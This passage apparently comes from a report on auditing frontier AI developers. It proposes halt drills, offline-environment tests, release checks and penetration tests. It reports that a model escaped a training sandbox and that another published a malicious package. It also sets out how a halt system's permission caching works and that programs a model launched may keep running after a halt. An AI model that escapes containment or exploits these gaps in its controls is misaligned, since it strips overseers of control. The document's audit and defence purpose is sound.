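| The test environment has no live internet | Read the rule and the network diagram | Check the sign-off before each test and later configuration changes | Permission to run a program inside, including at suppliers |
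| Risk assessment comes before release | Find a dated, signed assessment | Compare its edit history and approval emails with the first outside use | The assessed model, the released model, and the release system |
| Model weights are protected | Read the security policy and any certificate | Compare access lists and copying logs with current staff | Hired attackers, a basic account, and a decoy file |

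### An unannounced halt drill

OpenAI built a central system, Control Room, to track the jobs in which its models run during research and to stop them when something looks wrong. The system halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), explains the mechanism. A monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job to stop. The next time that job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. The delay arises because the software keeps recent permissions in temporary storage. If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses every request.

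Before testing how quickly a developer can stop a job, the auditor has to decide when to start timing. OpenAI counts from the decision to intervene, while 凤凰网 counts from when Control Room receives the order. Neither includes the time someone takes to notice an alert. If an engineer takes 20 minutes to notice a 3 a.m. alert, the job may run for more than 20 minutes after the alert while the company still meets its 35-second limit. The auditor should therefore record the times of the alert, the decision, the order and the last output.

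Logs of past halts are an easy way to check operation, but they cover only jobs that Control Room knew about and that someone decided to stop. An unannounced drill could cover more. The auditor first agrees with one or two senior people on which jobs are off limits, who can call off the drill, and how much lost work the company will accept. The senior people keep the date from everyone else. She then takes a list of running jobs from the system that allocates the chips rather than from Control Room, because it may include jobs Control Room has missed. She picks some at random from each type, such as training, evaluation and data processing, and makes sure that a few are in the middle of a long answer.

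The auditor chooses a time, perhaps late on a Sunday, and has the engineer on duty order the halts through the usual channel. After checking that all the clocks agree, she reads the time of the last output from the machines that run the model. The company then restarts each job from its last saved state.

If one job keeps producing output for 50 seconds, the claim is false as stated. If 20 test halts all succeed, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 14%. She can also compare the stopping times with the published mechanism. If stored permissions last up to 35 seconds, stopping times should be spread fairly evenly below that limit, averaging about 17 seconds. A very different pattern would suggest that the published explanation is wrong or out of date.

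Two variations would test the rest of the system. The auditor could plant a harmless signal that the monitors ought to flag, and start timing from there. She could also switch off Control Room for an isolated group of machines and check that the model stops. OpenAI's claim is a good one to audit because it includes a number and a drill reveals almost nothing secret. But the claim covers only research jobs, not OpenAI's public products. It also covers only model output, so a program that a model started before the halt might keep running.

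### A waiting period and an offline environment

Anthropic's 14-day wait, which Amodei announced in November, also has a specific length but needs a clearer definition. It could start when training ends, when the first employee gets access, or when safety tests begin. "Capabilities research" is hard to separate from other work, since a safety team that builds a better coding tool for its own experiments may also help others train the next model faster.

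Once the company has settled the definitions, the auditor can use a computer to search every use of the new model in the first 14 days, rather than a sample, and sort the uses by team. For an outcome test, a capabilities researcher tries to open the model on day five. If it opens, the 14-day wait depends on people remembering the rule, which is worth knowing even if nobody has broken it. The auditor should also ask about earlier versions from the same training run, because one could be nearly as capable as the finished model and a rule about "new models" might not cover it.

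OpenAI now trains its frontier models in an environment without internet access, and the training job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

An auditor can test whether an environment is isolated by running a small, harmless program in it that tries to contact a server she controls. If a message arrives, the environment is not offline. This test takes minutes, and it would very probably have found the open connections behind the incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta if she had run it in the supplier's environment. To test the automatic stop, she could open a connection in a separate copy of the environment and see whether the job ends and an alert goes out.

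OpenAI's models got out in July by exploiting a flaw nobody knew about. A simple program would not have found it, so testing for such flaws takes a much stronger attacker. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company used its strongest models to attack its new defences and that they found, among other things, new paths to the internet. Few auditors could afford a test like this, but OpenAI designed it and judged the results itself, so an auditor could usefully repeat part of it to check whether the repairs hold.

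### Assessment before release, and penetration testing

To check whether a company finished its risk assessment before release, an auditor has to establish when the assessment was finished and what counts as release. The date on the cover may be that of a draft, and "release" could mean a public launch, a preview for a few customers or use by the company's own staff. OpenAI's legal framework applies its risk assessment to models it has deployed externally and only "in some cases" to internal ones. OpenAI's later *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. If that became a rule, an auditor would have to compare the documents with the training schedule instead of the launch date.

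In the outcome test, the auditor tries to push a dummy release through the company's system without an assessment attached, and the system should block it. She also re-runs a few of the evaluations on the model that customers received. If the scores differ from those in the assessment, the company may have assessed a different version or chosen its best results. She should see the raw results too, since a summary can hide errors like the miscounted answer in Anthropic's staff survey.

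Penetration testing is the natural precedent for testing how well a developer protects its model weights. A company hires skilled attackers who, under agreed rules, try to reach a goal such as stealing particular data by combining weaknesses that look minor individually. They report what they found, ranked by severity, and recommend repairs, which they often return to test. An ISO 27001 auditor may never run such a test. At an AI developer, the testers could start with an ordinary employee's account and try to remove a decoy file the size of a set of weights. The auditor would learn whether they succeeded and whether anyone noticed, without touching the real weights.

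*Frontier AI Auditing* points out that if a hired team gets in easily, a criminal group of similar skill could too. But the team's failure is only weak evidence that a government's attackers would also fail, because their resources are difficult and expensive to imitate. Security specialists worry most about government attackers. At least two frontier AI companies have already lost research secrets to theft.

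### What outside examiners have seen

At the start of 2026, outside examiners mostly got black-box access, often only for days or a few weeks before a release. The deepest pilots identified in *Frontier AI Auditing* also gave them a limited set of internal documents, the model's chain of thought, versions that refused fewer requests, and one staff interview. Examiners rarely if ever saw training data or the model's internal workings. They also faced practical obstacles, such as tight limits on how many questions they could send and models that changed in the middle of a test.

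Government institutes have had somewhat deeper access than most. The UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). That is wide coverage, but at about one model every 24 days, it leaves little time for each. These assessments mainly test what a model can do and don't establish whether the developer follows its own rules.

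Private evaluators have also concentrated on models. Irregular tests models' hacking ability for several developers, and the non-profit Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. The public sometimes learns very little about such work. For example, Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessor.

METR has come closest to auditing a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's investigation of this year's test incidents, which includes talking to employees, has several features of AAL-2, though it covers only one subject.

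Some examiners have tested safeguards directly. The UK institute, for example, developed a jailbreak for an OpenAI model. But none appears to have published a test of how quickly a developer can stop a job or whether it would notice someone copying the weights.

### Results that go stale

Audit findings about an AI model go out of date quickly. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* cites an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would miss two or three of them. According to the paper, findings about a model's behaviour will probably go out of date fastest, since people keep discovering new ways around safeguards. Findings about the surrounding systems, such as access controls and logging, last longer, and findings about governance last longest.

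Companies and auditors have a reason to prefer auditing governance, because an audit of reporting lines is cheap, interferes little with releases and stays valid for a year or more. However, it provides less evidence than other kinds of audit about whether a particular safeguard works.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes timing each check according to how fast the thing being checked changes. An auditor might review governance once or twice a year, look again after each major release or incident, and run automatic monitors continuously on settings that can change overnight. The auditor would state which model version and configuration each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion would expire if either changed.

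The quarterly tests for AIUC-1, the certificate for AI agents that Desai cited as progress, are a step in this direction. With quarterly tests, the latest results are about six weeks old on average, compared with six months for yearly tests. Quarterly testing would still miss a safeguard that someone turned off after one test and restored before the next. But an auditor of an AI developer could use the same schedule, since a halt drill or a check for internet access takes little effort to repeat.

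### Security, skills and candour

Every outsider with access is another possible source of leaks. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, worked with 39 experts to identify seven kinds of risk. These include model theft, stolen login details and access that stays open after the evaluation ends, much like a departed employee's account that was never closed. They recommend familiar precautions, such as giving evaluators only the access they need and ending it on a fixed date. Developers can also use this real danger as an excuse to refuse access. The danger applies much more to white-box testing than to most of the live tests described here, in which the auditor may learn only a stopping time or whether a message got out.

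Possible reviewers also lack different skills. In Homewood and colleagues' comparison, the large accounting firms score high on compliance work and low on AI expertise, while firms such as METR score the other way round. A joint team could cover both, but testing four of the five claims above takes mainly ordinary IT and security skills. Only re-running a company's evaluations requires people who understand how to test advanced models, so an accounting firm couldn't fairly cite a lack of AI specialists as its reason for skipping the other four.

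Employees may hold back in interviews. Homewood and colleagues list fear of retaliation, confidentiality agreements and the belief that speaking up changes nothing as reasons. Employees who own shares also have a financial reason to stay quiet, since a finding that delays a release could lower the shares' value. If staff expect auditors to read their messages, they may move awkward conversations somewhere that leaves no record. Companies can reduce the problem with private interviews, anonymous surveys and a clear statement of what staff may disclose, which METR's agreement with Anthropic partly provides. Live tests also help, because results such as a job's stopping time do not depend on what employees choose to say.

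### When every control works

No compliance test can close a means-ends gap. An auditor could run a hundred halt drills and confirm the 35-second limit each time without learning whether 35 seconds is fast enough. In that time, a program can send about 4 gigabytes over an ordinary one-gigabit connection, far more than a list of stolen passwords. For slower harms, 35 seconds would be fast enough. The malicious package that Anthropic's model published reached 15 systems over about an hour, and a quick halt would have prevented most of that. But Anthropic took months to notice, so a faster halt would have made no difference.

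Even at assurance level AAL-4, an auditor could rule out deception and still only confirm that a company follows a weak rule. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors judge developers against laws and good industry practice as well as their own claims, because a company could otherwise pass by claiming almost nothing. It acknowledges that existing regulations contain few substantive standards to use.

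Near misses are probably the best evidence an auditor can get for now. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power treat them as early warnings of worse failures. For each incident in the past year, an auditor could ask which controls worked as written and still failed to prevent it. The auditor could also check whether the company changed those controls or only reminded staff to follow them.
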